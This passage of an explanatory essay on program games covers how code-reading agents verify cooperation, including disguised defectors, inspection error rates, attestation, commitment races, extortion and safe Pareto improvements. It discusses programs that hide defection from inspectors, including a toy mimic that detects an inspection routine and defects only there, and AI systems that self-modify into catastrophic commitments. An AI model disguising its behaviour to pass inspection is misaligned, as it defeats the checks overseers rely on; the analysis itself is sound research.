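This protects Anna's private information, but it does not reduce how much of the code must be visible. She can safely reveal her strength only because her program can first check what Ben's will do with the information. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical. In the example, though, Ben would need to expose only the part of his program that makes the offer, as long as Anna's program could verify that nothing else in his code overrides it.

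## Whether an agent can credibly pass for another type

Suppose Ben's program cooperates only with programs that it classifies as FairBots. Anna is now a program herself, can edit her own code and would normally defect. She wants Ben's cooperation, and she has four ways to try for it:

1. She can put a false label on her code, such as a comment that reads "this is FairBot".
2. She can write code that looks like FairBot's but contains a hidden line that makes her defect.
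3. She can replace all her code with FairBot's.
4. She can keep her own code, write a separate FairBot and send it to play in her place.

The false label and the hidden line are camouflage, because they make Anna look like a FairBot while she can still defect. Replacing her code is a commitment, because it makes her a real FairBot, and Ben gets 2. If she sends a separate FairBot, Ben also plays against a real cooperator, although Anna herself hasn't changed.

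If Ben's inspection persuades Anna to rewrite herself, it has worked. It fails when it accepts her while she can still defect.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

Philosophers and economists argued about this long before anyone built such programs. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* always does what is best for itself, so it defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with agents it recognises as constrained maximizers and defects against the rest. Gauthier argued that a rational agent would choose to become a constrained maximizer, because two constrained maximizers playing each other get 2 each, while two straightforward maximizers get 0.

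Gauthier wrote that constrained maximization is "not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise", a line quoted by MacIntosh (1989) in *Two Gauthiers?*.

MacIntosh asks what stops an agent from dropping its disposition. Suppose Ben moves first and cooperates because he can see that Anna is a constrained maximizer. Anna no longer needs her disposition, and she would get 3 instead of 2 by dropping it. If Ben knows that she can drop it, he has no reason to cooperate. The disposition is therefore useful only if it is permanent, and MacIntosh considers two ways to make it permanent.

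- Anna could acquire a mechanism, such as a compulsion or a very strong habit, that forces her to cooperate whatever she wants at the time. MacIntosh argues that her cooperation would then be neither rational nor voluntary.
- Anna could change her preferences, so that she values cooperating with like-minded agents for its own sake. If this is worth more than 1 point to her, she prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting Ben. MacIntosh favours this interpretation, although it means that nothing is really constraining her.

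Ben gets 2 either way, but the two versions of Anna would behave differently if they could edit themselves later. An agent held back by a mechanism would want to remove it, while one that values cooperation would have no such reason to edit itself. This matters little for a program that makes one move and stops, but a lot for an agent that keeps running.

Constrained maximization is also hard to write as a program. The rule "cooperate if the other would cooperate if you did" doesn't determine what happens when two programs both follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Danielson wrote an approximation that cooperates with itself and with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. He also wrote a program for what he calls reciprocal cooperation, which does the same except that it exploits CooperateBot. FairBot and PrudentBot differ in much the same way.

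Gauthier's argument needs agents to see each other's dispositions. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, objects that Gauthier considers only two dispositions and that nobody could make every possible disposition visible. Suppose there were a complete list of strategies, each with a move for every strategy on the list. We could then define a new strategy that does the opposite of whatever its opponent would do against the opponent's own copy. It would differ from each listed strategy in its move against that strategy, so the list wasn't complete. Program games avoid this contradiction by allowing only strategies that someone can write as a program.

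Wärneryd's own solution is to let players see only which class a strategy belongs to. In one of his examples, the first class contains strategies that cooperate with members of that class, and the second contains the rest. If Ben cooperates only with the first class, Anna can't join it and defect against him, because defecting would put her in the second class. Ben doesn't need to know whether she would also cooperate with defectors. This works because the model assumes players see each other's classes correctly. Wärneryd notes that if players reported their own strategies, they would have an incentive to lie.

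### Blushes and other signals

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) uses blushing as an example of how people can show their dispositions. A blush can embarrass someone by revealing a lie, but being known to blush can be a great advantage when others decide whom to trust.

In the theory that grew out of this idea, emotions such as sympathy make people generous and cause visible signs that are hard to fake. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) argues that if the signs are hard for defectors to produce, any mutation that lets defectors produce them more easily will spread. Making the signs harder to fake therefore doesn't protect cooperators for ever.

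According to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Frank took this arms race into account in his 1988 book, arguing that investment in scrutinising others should rise with the cost of meeting cheats. By the same reasoning, investment in manipulation should rise with the gains from cheating.

The game theorist Ken Binmore rejects the idea that people reliably reveal their dispositions. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), he calls it the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" and attributes it to both Gauthier and Frank. He says that Charles Darwin had already considered and rejected the idea, and that any newspaper contains plenty of examples of successful deceit.

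Binmore's objection is convincing for people but applies less clearly to programs. He had himself suggested studying players whose programs are written on their foreheads, which assumes that their dispositions can be read. Whether his objection applies to a program depends on how much an inspector can learn from reading that program.

### How good the inspection has to be

Suppose Ben's program inspects Anna's, cooperates if hers passes, and defects otherwise. The inspection catches a disguised defector with probability *d* and rejects a genuine cooperator with probability *f*.

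| Anna's program | Payoff if it passes | Payoff if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disguised defector** | 3 | 0 | 3(1 − *d*) |
| **Genuine cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2(1 − *f*) |

A genuine cooperator gets 0 rather than −1 when Ben's program rejects it, because it works out that his program will defect and defects too.

Disguise is the better choice when 3(1 − *d*) is greater than 2(1 − *f*), or equivalently when *d* is below (1 + 2*f*)/3. If Ben's program never rejects a genuine cooperator, it has to detect only a third of disguised defectors to remove this advantage. If it wrongly rejects a quarter of genuine cooperators, it has to detect half.

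Disguise may also lower a defector's payoff. If *d* is 0.25 and *f* is 0, a disguised defector averages 2.25 before that loss and a genuine cooperator averages 2, so a disguise that loses more than 0.25 is not worth having. A fairly unreliable test can therefore be enough if faking the feature it looks for lowers the payoff enough, which is the sensible part of Frank's idea.

For the ε-grounded FairBot, *d* is 1 − ε and *f* is 0, so the model again gives a limit of 2/3 on ε.

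#### When cooperators meet disguised defectors

So far, Anna has been choosing a program to send to one inspector. In a population, genuine cooperators also lose 1 whenever they accept a disguised defector. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds this kind of accidental exploitation to Gauthier's argument.

Suppose a share *r* of the population are genuine cooperators who always recognise each other, and the rest are disguised defectors. The cooperators average 2*r* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*), and the defectors average 3*r*(1 − *d*). The cooperators do better only if *d* is above 1/(1 + 2*r*).

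| Share of genuine cooperators | Cooperators do better if *d* is above |
|---|---|
| **90%** | 0.36 |
| **50%** | 0.50 |
| **10%** | 0.83 |

Cooperators therefore need much better inspection to become established among disguised defectors than to hold their ground once they are common.

Franssen still finds Gauthier's argument defective. He argues that it may apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. This matters less for program games, where the programs follow fixed rules. But the designers choose those rules strategically, so it still matters what each designer expects the others to submit.

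#### Whether inspecting is worth the trouble

An inspection that would deter disguise can still leave the inspector worse off than not inspecting. Suppose 10% of the programs Ben meets are disguised defectors, *d* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.05. A disguised defector averages 1.5 and a genuine cooperator 1.9, so a program does better by cooperating genuinely. But Ben averages 1.66 if he inspects and 1.7 if he cooperates with everyone, because he loses more by rejecting genuine cooperators than he saves by catching defectors.

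If everyone stops inspecting for this reason, disguise becomes profitable again. Binmore similarly argues that the American tax authorities audit people because nearly everybody would learn to cheat otherwise, and that most people paying is no reason to stop. A program can give others a reason to keep inspecting by refusing to cooperate with programs that cooperate with defectors, as PrudentBot does.

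### How well people read each other

Some experiments suggest that people can recognise cooperators. In a 1993 study by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, participants who talked for half an hour before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma predicted each other's choices better than chance. They knew the game was coming and could make promises about it. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) regard this design as valuable because much of the other evidence comes from situations where people had little reason to deceive anyone.

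Manson and colleagues found much less accuracy. They put 105 students into groups of three strangers, let each group chat for ten minutes and only then told them they would play a Prisoner's Dilemma for real money. The students cooperated in 66% of their choices, but they couldn't predict each other's choices better than chance. Neither could people who watched a video of the conversation knowing what they would have to guess. Viewers who didn't know did best, but they were significantly accurate only about people of the opposite sex. Four gestures that earlier research had linked to defection, including crossing one's arms and touching one's face, didn't predict it in this study.

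Predictions that beat chance may still be too inaccurate for cooperators to earn more than defectors. Suppose people reject 40% of defectors and 20% of cooperators. Defectors still earn 1.8 on average, while cooperators earn 1.6. Fehr and Fischbacher report this pattern in *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), where participants predicted choices better than chance, yet selfish players earned more than conditional cooperators. Frank's reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), defends his version of the theory, which he relates to the idea that altruism can survive if some observable feature reliably signals it. The disagreement is about how reliable real signals are.

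Cooperators can also benefit from choosing their partners even when they cannot read them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes in which players could decline to play. People who intended to cooperate did better with this option than without it. This was apparently because they expected others to resemble themselves and so played more often, not because they judged anyone's character correctly.

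### The secret handshake

A signal can start cooperation even if it is unrelated to honesty. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, imagines a mutant that sends a signal no one else uses. The mutant cooperates with others that send the signal and treats everyone else as the existing population does. Robson calls this the *secret handshake*.

In a population of DefectBots, such a mutant gets 0 against a DefectBot, like everyone else, and 2 against another mutant. If 10% of the population use the handshake, they average 0.2 and the DefectBots average 0, so the handshake spreads.

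Another mutant can copy the signal but defect. If handshakers make up a share *h* of the population and imitators a share *i*, handshakers get an average payoff of 2*h* − *i* and imitators get 3*h*. Imitators always do better, so they eventually replace the handshakers. Robson therefore found that the gain is temporary in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, show that once imitators have taken over, a new group can arise with a different handshake that the imitators don't know. Cooperation returns until imitators copy the new signal, and then the cycle repeats. In their model, where sending a signal lowers an agent's payoff, cooperation occurs half the time on average as mutations become extremely rare. When mutations are more frequent, cooperation can last for long periods in their simulations.

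Cooperation is generally more common when mutual cooperation yields a much higher payoff than mutual defection, and exploiting a cooperator adds little to that payoff. But in some cases, raising the reward for exploitation increases cooperation, which surprised Wiseman and Yilankaya.

Imitators can copy the handshake and still choose their move freely. CliqueBot avoids this problem by using the program's entire text as the signal.

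### What a mimic has to copy

Labels are the easiest thing to copy, because a comment takes seconds to write and has no effect on what the program does. Copying code takes more work, though a mimic can often copy almost everything and change only the part that matters:

```
Mimic(other_program):
    if other_program contains the word "inspect":
        return "defect"
    else:
        return FairBot(other_program)
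```

Suppose Ben's program contains a routine called "inspect". The mimic defects against programs that contain this routine and behaves like FairBot towards the rest. Ben will probably accept the mimic if he checks only how much of its code resembles FairBot's, or tests it only against a few standard programs that lack the routine.

But if Ben's program runs the mimic with his own code as input, the mimic defects just as it would in the real game. Behavior is therefore the hardest thing to fake, provided the inspector tests the right behavior and the program can't distinguish the test from the game.

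The methods from the earlier sections have the following error rates when they inspect an unfamiliar program.

| Inspection method | Chance of catching a disguised defector (*d*) | Chance of rejecting a genuine cooperator (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Search for a label** | Near 0 once defectors know the label | High for programs without the label |
| **Compare the whole text with one's own** | 1 | Near 1 if someone else wrote the program |
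| **Search for a proof of cooperation** | 1 | Depends on how easily the code can be analysed |
| **Simulate, with ε = 0.05** | 0.95 | 0 if the simulation finishes |

A decision procedure is harder to classify. Anna's code could include a complete implementation of FDT and never call it, or call it and ignore the answer. To know whether she really decides by FDT, Ben has to trace how her code produces its move, and by then he could check the move itself.

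If the inspector can't see the part of the program that determines the move, the theorem on undetectable deviations implies that only the ordinary equilibrium, mutual defection, remains.

### Rice's theorem and readable code

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general limit on what an inspector can learn from code. The limit applies to properties of what programs do, rather than how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property. "Cooperates with Ben's program" is such a property.

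The argument relies on Alan Turing's earlier proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

1. Suppose Ben had a perfect inspector that could always tell whether a program would cooperate with his.
2. Take any program X, and write a new program that first runs X, ignores the result and then cooperates.
3. The new program cooperates if X stops. If X runs for ever, the new program never reaches the instruction to cooperate.
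4. Ben's inspector would therefore reveal whether X stops. Since X could be any program, this contradicts Turing's result.

The theorem rules out only an inspector that is right about every program, so it doesn't imply that a clever enough defector can always get past inspection. An inspector that accepts a program only when it finds a proof of cooperation never accepts a defector, so *d* is 1. Its only mistakes are rejecting some genuine cooperators because it can't prove that they cooperate.

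The theorem also assumes that programs can run without limit. If the rules stop every program after a minute, an inspector with enough time could run an opponent for the full minute and see what it does. The difficulty is then computing time, since two programs with the same limit can't each run the other in full and still have time to decide.

#### The reward for being understood

Rejecting unreadable programs gives designers a reason to write clearer code. Suppose Anna's program is a genuine cooperator, but its code is so convoluted that Ben's program rejects it 60% of the time. She averages 0.8 points. If she rewrites it so that his program rejects it only 10% of the time, she averages 1.8. The rewrite is worthwhile as long as the extra work and lost performance take away no more than 1 point. Critch and colleagues welcome this incentive in DupocBot.

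CupodBot creates the opposite incentive, because it cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. A defector that makes its code too complicated to analyse gets 3 against CupodBot, while one with simple code gets 0. Inspectors that cooperate with programs they can't analyse will probably encounter more such programs.

Clear code has drawbacks. A simpler program may be less capable, and an opponent that understands it may find a bug to exploit. Anna also has to know what kinds of code Ben's program can analyse, and she might need a different version for another inspector.

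She can reduce these drawbacks by putting the decision to cooperate in a short separate routine and leaving the rest of her program complicated. Ben's program then has to analyze the routine and check that nothing else can override it. This seems more practical than making the whole program readable, but ruling out an override may still be difficult if the rest of the program can change the routine's inputs or replace it.

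### Judging a program by its builder

Suppose Anna keeps her own code, which would defect, and sends a FairBot to play for her. Ben's program can prove that the FairBot will cooperate. Ben could still refuse to cooperate because a defector built it.

In a one-shot game, it would be a mistake for Ben to refuse to cooperate with the FairBot because of its origin. Both sides get 2 if he cooperates and 0 if he refuses. His refusal also gives Anna no reason to send a cooperator, since she would get nothing whatever she sent. He would be judging the bot by its ancestry, much like the predictor who judges players by nationality, filling the box for Scots and leaving it empty for the English.

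The objection to judging by origin is even stronger in a program game, because every program has a self-interested builder. Designers submit conditional cooperators to get higher payoffs for themselves, and most would defect if they could choose the move themselves after the other program had committed. If Ben rejected every program with a self-interested builder, he would have to reject his own program too.

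A program's origin matters when inspection is unreliable. Suppose 95% of the programs from Anna's workshop are disguised defectors, and Ben's inspection catches half of them without rejecting any genuine cooperators. About 90% of the programs that pass are still defectors. Ben would average −0.71 by cooperating with them, so he should refuse. If his inspection catches 95% of the defectors, about 49% of the programs that pass are defectors, and he averages 0.54 by cooperating. If his inspection were perfect, the workshop's record would not matter.

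An agent's origin also matters if its builder keeps control of it. Anna might be able to update her FairBot after Ben inspects it, switch it off before it moves, or take back the benefits some other way. Ben is then dealing with Anna and her FairBot together, and he has to inspect whatever determines the final outcome. He may also have to consider why she sent this successor, since a builder can use a successor to commit first and demand a larger share.

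Ben should therefore judge the successor if he can verify it and its builder has given up control. Otherwise, the builder's type is useful evidence about what the successor will do.

### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

The theory of program games assumes that each program receives the other's actual code. In practice, Anna could show Ben FairBot's code but run DefectBot. This deception is more basic than hiding a line in the code, and Ben couldn't detect it even if he perfectly understood the code he was shown.

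One remedy is *remote attestation*, in which a computer's hardware reports what software it has loaded:

1. A protected part of the processor calculates a hash of the program, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that can be traced to the manufacturer.
3. Ben's program calculates the hash of the code that Anna showed, compares the two and checks the signature.

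Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors with features of this kind, and cloud companies rent out machines that use them. Ben has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. Researchers have repeatedly broken such protections, in some cases extracting the secret keys that sign the reports. Manufacturers also tend not to promise protection against some physical attacks. That is a serious gap if Anna owns the machine, since she has physical access and a reason to cheat. Attestation is more convincing when a third party owns the machine.

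Cryptographic proofs of computation don't require trust in the hardware. Anna first publishes a hash that commits her to one program. When the program moves, she supplies a proof that this program, given Ben's code as input, produced that move. Ben can check the proof much faster than he could repeat the computation, and some versions let Anna keep parts of the program secret. But producing the proof can take thousands of times as much computation as running the program. Researchers have produced such proofs for neural networks, including language models, though the extra computation is still a serious obstacle for large ones.

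Another problem is that the proof exists only after Anna's program has moved, so Ben's program can't check it beforehand. The rules of the game therefore have to reject any move that arrives without a valid proof.

Neither method ensures that Anna acts on the program's answer. She could run a real FairBot on a certified machine, get the answer "cooperate" and then defect herself. In a program game, the output *is* the move, but somebody has to enforce this. In the tournaments on LessWrong and Manifold, the organisers did so by running all the entries themselves. A smart contract, a public program run by the computers of a blockchain network, also makes its output binding when it directly controls the money at stake. These arrangements work best when the whole interaction takes place inside the system, and they can't, for example, force a company to keep a promise about its factories.

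A certificate for one copy of a program also doesn't cover other copies that Anna may be running elsewhere. Even if Ben knows which trained model he is facing, it may contain behaviour that appears only in conditions nobody has tested.

### How to find out

Theory already gives most of the answer for small programs on a trusted host. Nobody has established how often a proof-based inspector would reject useful programs that would cooperate, or how often a defector could get past an inspector that understands only part of a large program.

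An experiment could measure both. One team would write genuine cooperators, another would write disguised defectors, and a third would write inspectors. A neutral host would run all the programs, so that nobody could show one program and run another. The team writing defectors would see the inspectors' code and earn money for every defector that passed as a cooperator. The researchers could then compare *d* with (1 + 2*f*)/3 and repeat the test with larger programs.

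The teams would need many rounds to adapt, and a single round would probably make inspection look better than it is. Binmore points out that slightly more than half of people cooperate when they first play a Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory, but that in experiments on contributing to a common fund, about 90% end up giving nothing after enough practice. Gauthier's assumption would be reasonable for programs of that size if *d* stayed above the threshold after the defectors' designers had stopped improving. If *d* kept falling below the threshold after each improvement to the inspectors, Binmore's objection would apply to programs as well as to people.

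## The cost of being known as an agent that gives way

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ben gains nothing by visibly committing to defect, because Anna's best reply is to defect too. In some other games, the best reply to an aggressive move is to give way, so a program that reads its opponent and adapts can do much worse than one that reads nothing.

In a *demand game* over $10, Anna and Ben each name a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets what they named. Otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose Anna's program predicts Ben's number and makes the best reply. Ben knows this, so he submits a program that always names 9. Her program's best reply is 1, because naming more would get her nothing, so she gets $1 and Ben gets $9.

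Anna can't do better with a different program, since Ben's program ignores her code. The two programs therefore form a program equilibrium, provided hers wouldn't also give way to a demand for all $10.

Two equally good predictors can presumably settle on $5 each, but a person who can't predict anything could take $9 from either of them. According to Dai, the person would reason that the predictor will work out any demand and make the best reply to it, so the person should demand $9. He thinks UDT has this weakness because it still adapts to facts it can calculate, including another program's output. He considers it an open question how to stop UDT from doing this without causing other problems.

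The short story *Funk-tunul’s Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* applies the game to a population. Agents called ceedeetee, who reason by CDT, name 5 when they meet each other. Then "9-bots" that always name 9 arrive, and the ceedeetee name 1 against them. If a share *p* of the population are ceedeetee, they average 1 + 4*p* dollars and the 9-bots average 9*p*. Agents with higher payoffs leave more descendants, so the population settles at one fifth ceedeetee, where everybody averages $1.80 instead of $5.

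A commenter asked how the ceedeetee can tell whom they are facing. If they couldn't, the invasion would fail. With 9-bots at 10% of the population, a ceedeetee agent would average $4.50 by naming 5 and $1 by naming 1, so it would name 5 and the 9-bots would get nothing. Being able to see an opponent's type, which protects cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, helps the aggressors in this game.

### Chicken against a program that never swerves

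In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **Go straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

The fairest efficient arrangement is to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 2 to each driver on average. Kosoy uses the game to argue that no decision theory can be best against every opponent:

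1. Suppose an ideal theory X leads to a single outcome in every game.
2. Against a rock with "straight" written on it, X swerves, because −1 is better than −100. The rock gets 5.
3. When X meets a copy of itself, both are in the same position, so the outcome has to treat them alike. The best they can do is toss the coin and average 2.
4. Against X, the rock therefore does better than X does.

Dai replied that a rock isn't a decision theory, so losing to one is less puzzling than the CDT agent's advantage in 2TDT-1CDT. Kosoy's argument still seems right, but rocks have an advantage only while they are rare. If a share *r* of drivers are rocks, the rocks average 5 − 105*r* and the followers of X average 2 − 3*r*. Rocks stop spreading at about 3% of the population, whereas 9-bots reach 80%, because two rocks that meet crash, while two 9-bots each lose only the $1 they would have had by giving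 way.

### Commitment races

If fixed programs do well against adaptable ones, an adaptable agent has a reason to become fixed before its opponent does. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. So whichever agent commits first can largely control what the other does.

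An agent commits "first" if it commits before it learns of the other's commitment, regardless of clock time. An agent that keeps thinking may work out that its opponent has already committed, and then its best reply is to give way. Each agent therefore wants to commit early, while it still knows little about the consequences.

The disaster comes when both agents commit to not giving way without knowing about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war, although each only meant to protect itself.

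Readable code doesn't prevent this, because designers submit their programs before seeing each other's. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Anna and 1 to Ben, slot 2 is worth 1 to Anna and 3 to Ben, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, Anna and Ben don't meet and each gets 0.

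Anna expects Ben's program to pick slot 2 unless it reads a program that always picks slot 1, so she submits "always slot 1". Ben likewise expects Anna's program to give way to one that always picks slot 2, so he submits "always slot 2". The programs pick different slots and the meeting never happens, even though each can read the other's source code.

Each side might be able to promise to withdraw its demand if the two demands clash. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), explains that an agent might refuse because an opponent who saw the promise could make a high demand and wait for the withdrawal.

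One objection is that capable agents would see the disaster coming. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to see it. Another objection is that people rarely end up in such fights. He answers that a program can bind itself just by changing its code, and that reputation may restrain powerful AI systems less than it restrains people. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

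In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* claimed that a superintelligent AI (ASI) could escape a commitment race by committing before it simulated its opponent. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two demands from becoming a disaster.

### Refusing some of the time

Anna can also give way only some of the time. Yudkowsky suggested accepting an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the other agent gains nothing by making it. If $5 is fair and Ben demands $9, Anna's program names $1 with a probability slightly below 5/9 and otherwise names $5, which leaves both with nothing. Ben then averages slightly less than $9 × 5/9 = $5, so he would have done better to demand $5.

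| Ben's demand | Anna accepts with probability just below | Anna's average | Anna's payoff if she always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$6** | 83% | $3.33 | $4 |
| **$7** | 71% | $2.14 | $3 |
| **$8** | 63% | $1.25 | $2 |
| **$9** | 56% | $0.56 | $1 |

This is much gentler than refusing every unfair demand. If Ben honestly believes that $6 is his fair share, they still reach a deal about five times out of six. The same method works in Chicken, where Anna would swerve 97% of the time against a driver who never does. That driver would average 1.85, less than the 2 from the coin toss.

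The policy helps Anna only if it changes what opponents do. Suppose Ben would demand $9 from a program that always gives way, and Anna's policy of accepting that demand 55% of the time persuades him to demand $5 instead with probability *q*. She does better than by always giving way if *q* is above about 10%. In Chicken, *q* must be above about 50%, because even a 3% chance of refusing to give way leads to an occasional crash. If Ben fixed his demand before he could learn about her policy, *q* is 0 and she does worse than if she always gave way.

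Against 9-bots, a single refuser also does worse than the ceedeetee, averaging $0.55 to their $1. But if everyone except the 9-bots refused in this way, the 9-bots would always earn less than the refusers and would die out. Refusal therefore benefits the whole population at the refuser's expense, unless opponents can read her code and lower their demands for her in particular, in which case having readable code helps her.

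Anna also has to know Ben's payoffs to calculate the right probability, and the two need roughly similar ideas of what is fair. If each thinks $8 is their own fair share, they will rarely reach a deal.

### Refusing programs built to exploit

Anna could instead refuse only those opponents who became aggressive because they expected her to give way. She would accept $1 when playing a program that names 9 for unrelated reasons, but would refuse and get nothing when playing one that Ben wrote to name 9 after studying her code.

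But these two programs may be identical. Origin matters here because Anna's reply affects which programs people will build, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it was a mistake to judge a verified cooperator by its origin. To apply the rule, Anna has to know what Ben would have submitted if her program never gave way, and she may not be able to learn that from his program's code.

Intent can also be hard to identify. Nobody designed the 9-bots in the story to exploit the ceedeetee, but they spread because the ceedeetee gave way. Ben could get the same result by generating programs at random and keeping whichever earned most. An agent that refuses probabilistically doesn't need to identify intent, since it treats 9-bots the same whether or not someone designed them to exploit it.

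Carrying out an extortion threat leaves the threatener worse off, so the only reason to make one is to change the victim's behaviour. Some unwelcome conditions are not extortion. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is recovering its money, which it would want to do even if repossession never persuaded anyone to pay, so a borrower's refusal to give way wouldn't discourage it.

### Extortion by type

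The story's heroine, a ceedeetee agent called Funk-tunul, copies the 9-bots. She tells each ceedeetee agent that she will name 9, and it names 1. She names 1 when she meets a 9-bot. When 9-bots make up 80% of the population, she averages 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = $2.60, while everyone else averages $1.80. Her descendants, the funk-tunul, name 5 with each other and still take $9 from the ceedeetee.

Commenters disagreed about whether this has much to do with decision theory. One argued that Funk-tunul wins by being cleverer, since any ceedeetee agent that noticed how the others adapt would make the same announcement. That seems right about the announcement, since it causes the other agent's reply in the ordinary way. But if all the ceedeetee learned to do this, they would race to announce first, which the funk-tunul avoid among themselves.

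The other dispute is whether the funk-tunul should defy the 9-bots once they are numerous. Each time a funk-tunul agent defies a 9-bot, it loses $1 and the 9-bot loses $9. If agents meet at random, defiance can't raise the funk-tunul's own average payoff in that generation. A sentence in the story suggests that it might, but the story's author admitted in a comment that the sentence was hand-waving, because the model didn't give the result the plot needed.

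A commenter made the plot work by giving the funk-tunul a different goal. If they want to increase their share of the population, they should defy the 9-bots once there are enough funk-tunul, which is at about 7% when the ceedeetee are at 20%. The commenter added that CDT agents with that goal would apparently do the same. Another commenter pointed out that the ceedeetee could have committed to naming 5 from the start, leaving the 9-bots with nothing. The story therefore shows how much agents can lose by being known to give way, but it is weak evidence for one decision theory over another.

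### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach leaves the parties' demands unchanged but makes conflict between them less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced *safe Pareto improvements* (SPIs) in 2022. An SPI changes how the parties bargain so that all of them do at least as well as before, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two sides that would otherwise fight over a territory could accept a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would.

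DiGiovanni and colleagues build SPIs out of *renegotiation programs*. Each contains an ordinary program as its default and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is wasteful, each program proposes a replacement that is at least as good for both sides. If the proposals match, they play it. Otherwise, they play the default result.

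In the scheduling example, both could replace a clash between slots 1 and 2 with slot 3, so each would get 1 instead of 0. Neither would have lowered its demand, and each would behave exactly as before against a program that doesn't renegotiate.

The two sides still have to agree on a replacement, which could become a new bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program propose a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program. They show that, under certain assumptions about the designers' beliefs, each player can get at least its lowest payoff among all efficient outcomes.

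The value of this guarantee depends on the game. In Chicken, a driver's worst efficient outcome is to swerve while the other goes straight, so the guarantee is −1 instead of the −100 from a crash. In the demand game, giving all $10 to one player is efficient, so the guarantee is $0, which is no better than what a player gets when the demands clash.

Making clashes less harmful may also encourage them. Suppose two drivers, Anna and Ben, each get −1 instead of −100 when both go straight. If Ben goes straight, Anna now gets −1 whatever she does. If he swerves, she gets 5 by going straight and 0 by swerving. Going straight is therefore never worse for her and sometimes better. If Ben reasons the same way, both get −1, although they could have tossed a coin to decide who swerves and averaged 2 each.

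DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, where insured people take more risks. One remedy is *participation independence*, which requires a player to make the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't joined the SPI. A stricter condition requires the player to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. Researchers haven't settled which condition is necessary. DiGiovanni also says the 2024 algorithm needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

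### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is a safe Pareto improvement for threats. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

Suppose Anna's program guards her archive, and Ben may threaten to destroy the archive unless she pays. Before any bargaining, she tells the program to also protect a file of random digits that nobody needs, and to give it slightly more weight than the archive. If deleting the file is no harder for Ben than destroying the archive, he should threaten the file instead. If the program pays, he gets the same money as he would have for sparing the archive. If it refuses and he carries out the threat, Anna loses only the file.

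For this to work, the program has to be as likely to pay for the file as it would have been for the archive. If it pays less often, Ben will go back to threatening the archive. If it pays more often, Anna has made herself easier to exploit.

Ben also has to believe that the change is real. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* points out that he might see through a fake change or mistake a real one for a fake. In both cases he threatens the archive. If the change was real, Anna is no worse off than before, because her program still cares about the archive and responds to the threat as it always did.

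That reassurance assumes that Ben demands no more than before. He might expect a program with a surrogate goal to bargain harder because it has less to lose, and so raise his own demands or refuse to deal with it. Anna could reassure him by adopting the surrogate goal first and letting the changed program set its demands, because that program would give weight to what Ben threatens. If she set the demands first, she could make them reckless because she would expect to lose only the file.

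### What the other side can check

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate. Under this assumption, opponents whose offers the program doesn't match must treat it exactly as they would treat its default. The researchers find punishment implausible because the program treats those opponents just as its default would.

The later agenda expresses less confidence. An agent that responds to every detail of its opponent may be easy to exploit, as Anna's program was in the demand game. So an agent might look only at a coarse feature of its opponent, such as whether the opponent uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against those that do. Anna would then do worse because she is the type of agent that uses SPIs, even though her demands hadn't changed.

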